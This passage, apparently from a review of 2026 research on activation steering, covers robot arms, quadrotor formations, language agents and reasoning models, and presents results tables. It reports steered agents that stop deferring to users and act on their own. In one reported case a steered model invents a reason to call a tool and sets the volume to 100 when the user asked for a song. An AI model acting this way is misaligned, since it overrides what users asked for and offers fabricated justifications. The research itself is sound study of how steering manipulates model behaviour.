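| Fixed, strength 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed, strength 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
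| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Both controllers kept the success rate between 71% and 76%, but the robot moved at almost the same height and speed as without steering. Because mean height is a poor measure, Babu and colleagues also measured how far and how long the hand stayed above a threshold. On this measure, the robot averaged 96.2 without steering, 97.7 with the PID controller and 96.1 with the learned controller. Neither controller increased a similar measure of fast movement. The controllers seem to have preserved success on LIBERO largely by steering very little.

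Babu and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They explain that the learned controller reduces its push when extra height would interfere with the task, and on LIBERO-Goal the robot spent less time high up than it did without steering. The comparison with strength 20 also makes feedback control look better than it is, because a fixed strength of 10 preserved success just as well as the PID controller did when steering for height.

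The results were better on a second set of simulated tasks, based on the BridgeData V2 collection. The learned controller raised the height measure from 39.2 to 48.1, about as much as fixed steering at strength 20. Success was 47.6%, compared with 40% for the unsteered robot and 12.5% with fixed steering. In the speed test, the learned controller raised mean speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s with 48.9% success, whereas fixed steering reached 25.2 cm/s but cut success to 14.9%. The learned controller therefore changed behaviour usefully without the drop in success seen with fixed steering. Success may have exceeded the unsteered level because the learned controller was also trained to complete the tasks.

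### Learned edits for flying robots

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, got much larger changes in behaviour with a related method, CLAE. They started from a trained network that flies eight small quadrotors to their goals without collisions, and they never changed its weights. They trained an SAE on one layer and chose the features that correlated most with the behaviour they wanted to change. At every step, a second network edits each chosen feature ℓ:

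ℓ′ = m·ℓ + c

Setting m = 1 and c = 0 leaves the feature unchanged. The second network learned to choose m and c by reinforcement learning in simulated flights, so the researchers never had to use a steering strength set on fixed inputs.

In one test, each group of four quadrotors had to fly in a square formation. Formation error measures how much the distances between the quadrotors differ from those in the desired square.

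| Method | Formation error | Flights without collision |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Fixed push along one feature | 0.466 | 22.3% |
| Learned, c only | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Learned, m only | 0.276 | 99.2% |
| CLAE | 0.086 | 98.5% |

Each figure covers the same 1,000 simulated environments. The fixed push made the formation worse and caused many collisions. Adding a learned amount to each feature corrected the formation but made flying less safe, and only the combination of m and c did well on both measures. CLAE also cut the error in following a prescribed velocity from 0.322 to 0.085 m/s, while a fixed push cut it only to 0.305. It reduced the quadrotors' exposure to cameras by about two thirds.

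The fixed push was at a disadvantage because it had no information about the other quadrotors, while CLAE's second network received their relative positions and trained on the formation. A fairer comparison is with a network that had the same inputs, reward and amount of training but corrected the quadrotors' commands instead of their activations. Its formation error was 0.247, so editing the activations seems to have helped. Inserting the SAE without edits left the error at 0.284, so the SAE itself did not cause the improvement.

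Das and colleagues also flew four real quadrotors with the networks trained in simulation, and the steered group stayed together around an obstacle that had split the unsteered group. The researchers attribute the results to small edits that build up over many steps. Applying the same edits to recorded states would show how much of the change is already present in a single action. They don't guarantee that the edited system is stable, which matters more here than for a fixed push because the second network reacts to situations its own edits have created.

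### Steering an agent over several turns

A language agent has nothing like hand height for a controller to measure at every turn, so researchers usually keep the steering strength fixed throughout a run. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B this way on five traits, such as autonomy and persistence. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on SAE features and converted its weights into a steering direction. The agent then worked on 50 scenarios under each of 36 conditions, for up to five turns, with tool replies prepared in advance.

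The autonomy direction had the largest effect. The table shows what happened when Yap applied it at every token.

| Strength | Questions to the user per run | Other tool calls per run | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

At strengths of 2 and 3, the agent mostly stopped asking the user for help and searched the web or ran code instead. At 5, it made no tool calls at all. A midpoint can't describe an effect that rises and then collapses, and the effects for other traits changed differently with strength. Steering toward eagerness to use tools made runs without a tool call more common at a strength of 2 (58%) but less common at 3 (26%). At 3, the agent averaged more than four calls per run, mostly web searches. Steering toward persistence or risk-taking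 reduced questions to the user but didn't reliably lead to other actions.

Yap concludes that all five directions act mainly on one disposition, acting independently instead of deferring to the user. The measure of autonomy weakens this conclusion, because it counts any run in which the agent asks the user nothing as autonomous, even if the agent has stopped using tools. The collapsed agent at strength 5 therefore gets a perfect autonomy score.

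The effect also depended on when the model was steered. At a strength of 2, steering only while the model read its prompt raised the number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 1.16 per run. Steering only while it wrote had no detectable effect. Yap infers from this that the model chooses between asking and acting while reading. But the experiment tried only two strengths during writing, and steering during both phases produced 2.10 calls, so steering during writing may still add to the effect when the model has also been steered while reading.

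These results don't show whether the effect lasts. Yap counted actions over whole five-turn runs, so steering that worked only on the first turn could give the same totals as steering that worked equally on all five. Comparing the effect turn by turn would help, but learning much about agents that work for hours would also require longer runs.

One known risk in long runs comes from the activations that a language model stores for text it has already processed. Pinto cites Kang and colleagues, who attribute the breakdown of long steered conversations to these stored activations. Each steered token leaves altered activations behind, and while steering continues, the model computes later tokens from more and more of them. Pinto recomputed all activations at every turn, but because the steering was the same each time, this may have recreated the same altered activations. Pinto also directly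 compared stored and recomputed activations, with 7,400 runs of each, but left the main questions unscored because the plan required identical task sets and one set had 199 tasks while the other had 200.

Social scientists also want steering to last, because they use language models to simulate people in experiments. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, steered Llama-3.3-70B in four such tasks. In one, 40 simulated people chose between a certain 50 tokens and an even chance of a larger or smaller prize. Steering with SAE features or probes often worked better than telling the model what kind of person to be, though the advantage narrowed when the prompt included worked examples or asked for written reasoning. Each task ended with a single choice or list, so the study didn't test whether a simulated person would stay cautious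 through a long negotiation.

### When the model reasons before it acts

A model that writes out its reasoning has many chances to undo the effect of steering or strengthen it, even within one turn, because each sentence becomes part of its input. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this on decisions about whether to call a tool. They took a model's activations just before it began to reason, averaged them separately for prompts where it went on to call a tool and prompts where it didn't, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. They steered the model both while it read the prompt and while it wrote.

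The researchers could also switch off reasoning in Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often steering at a strength of 12 reversed the decision on 100 new prompts per test from the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks.

| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, towards a tool call | 62% | 29% |
| When2Call, away from a tool call | 49% | 18% |
| BFCL, towards a tool call | 53% | 27% |
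| BFCL, away from a tool call | 26% | 20% |

The first column is higher than the second in every test, whereas it would be lower if reasoning usually corrected the push. The reasoning text may have reinforced the push, or the push may have had more effect because it acted on more tokens. A researcher could separate these explanations by stopping the steering when the reasoning ends, or by giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model and checking its decision.

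The content of the model's reasoning suggests that the reasoning reinforced steering towards a tool call. In one example, the user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it argued that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify how steering changed each response. Across both benchmarks and a second model, GLM-Z1-9B, these judges agreed on 161 cases in which steering towards a tool call had succeeded. In 156 of them, the reasoning contained either invented support for the call or a reason against it that was then dismissed.

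Pushes away from a tool call met more resistance. The judges agreed that such a push mainly made the model hesitate and reconsider in 105 cases, and in 76 of these the model still called the tool. When Qwen3-4B resisted on When2Call, its average reasoning length grew from 208 to 477 tokens. The extra reasoning may have undone the push, or it may be a side effect of a push that was too weak to change the decision anyway.

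The right strength again depended on the model and the prompts. At a strength of 12, pushes towards a tool call reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call and 21% of GLM's. GLM's activations were much larger on BFCL, so the researchers used strengths of up to 30 there, and the pushes reversed up to 79% of its decisions. All of these tests ended with the model's decision, before any tool had replied.

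Training a model to reason can also make a steering direction stop working. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar steered two models with the same architecture on questions designed to tempt people into common errors of judgement. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the steering strength from −5 to +5 steadily lowered the share of tempting wrong answers from 69% to 31%. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version trained to reason at length, the same procedure changed the share by at most five percentage points, and not consistently up or down, although a probe could still tell the two kinds of answer apart. The reasoning model may have corrected for the steering as it wrote, or its midpoint may simply lie far outside the range tested. Liu and Sreedhar accept that recalibrated steering, or steering that changes during the reasoning, might still work.
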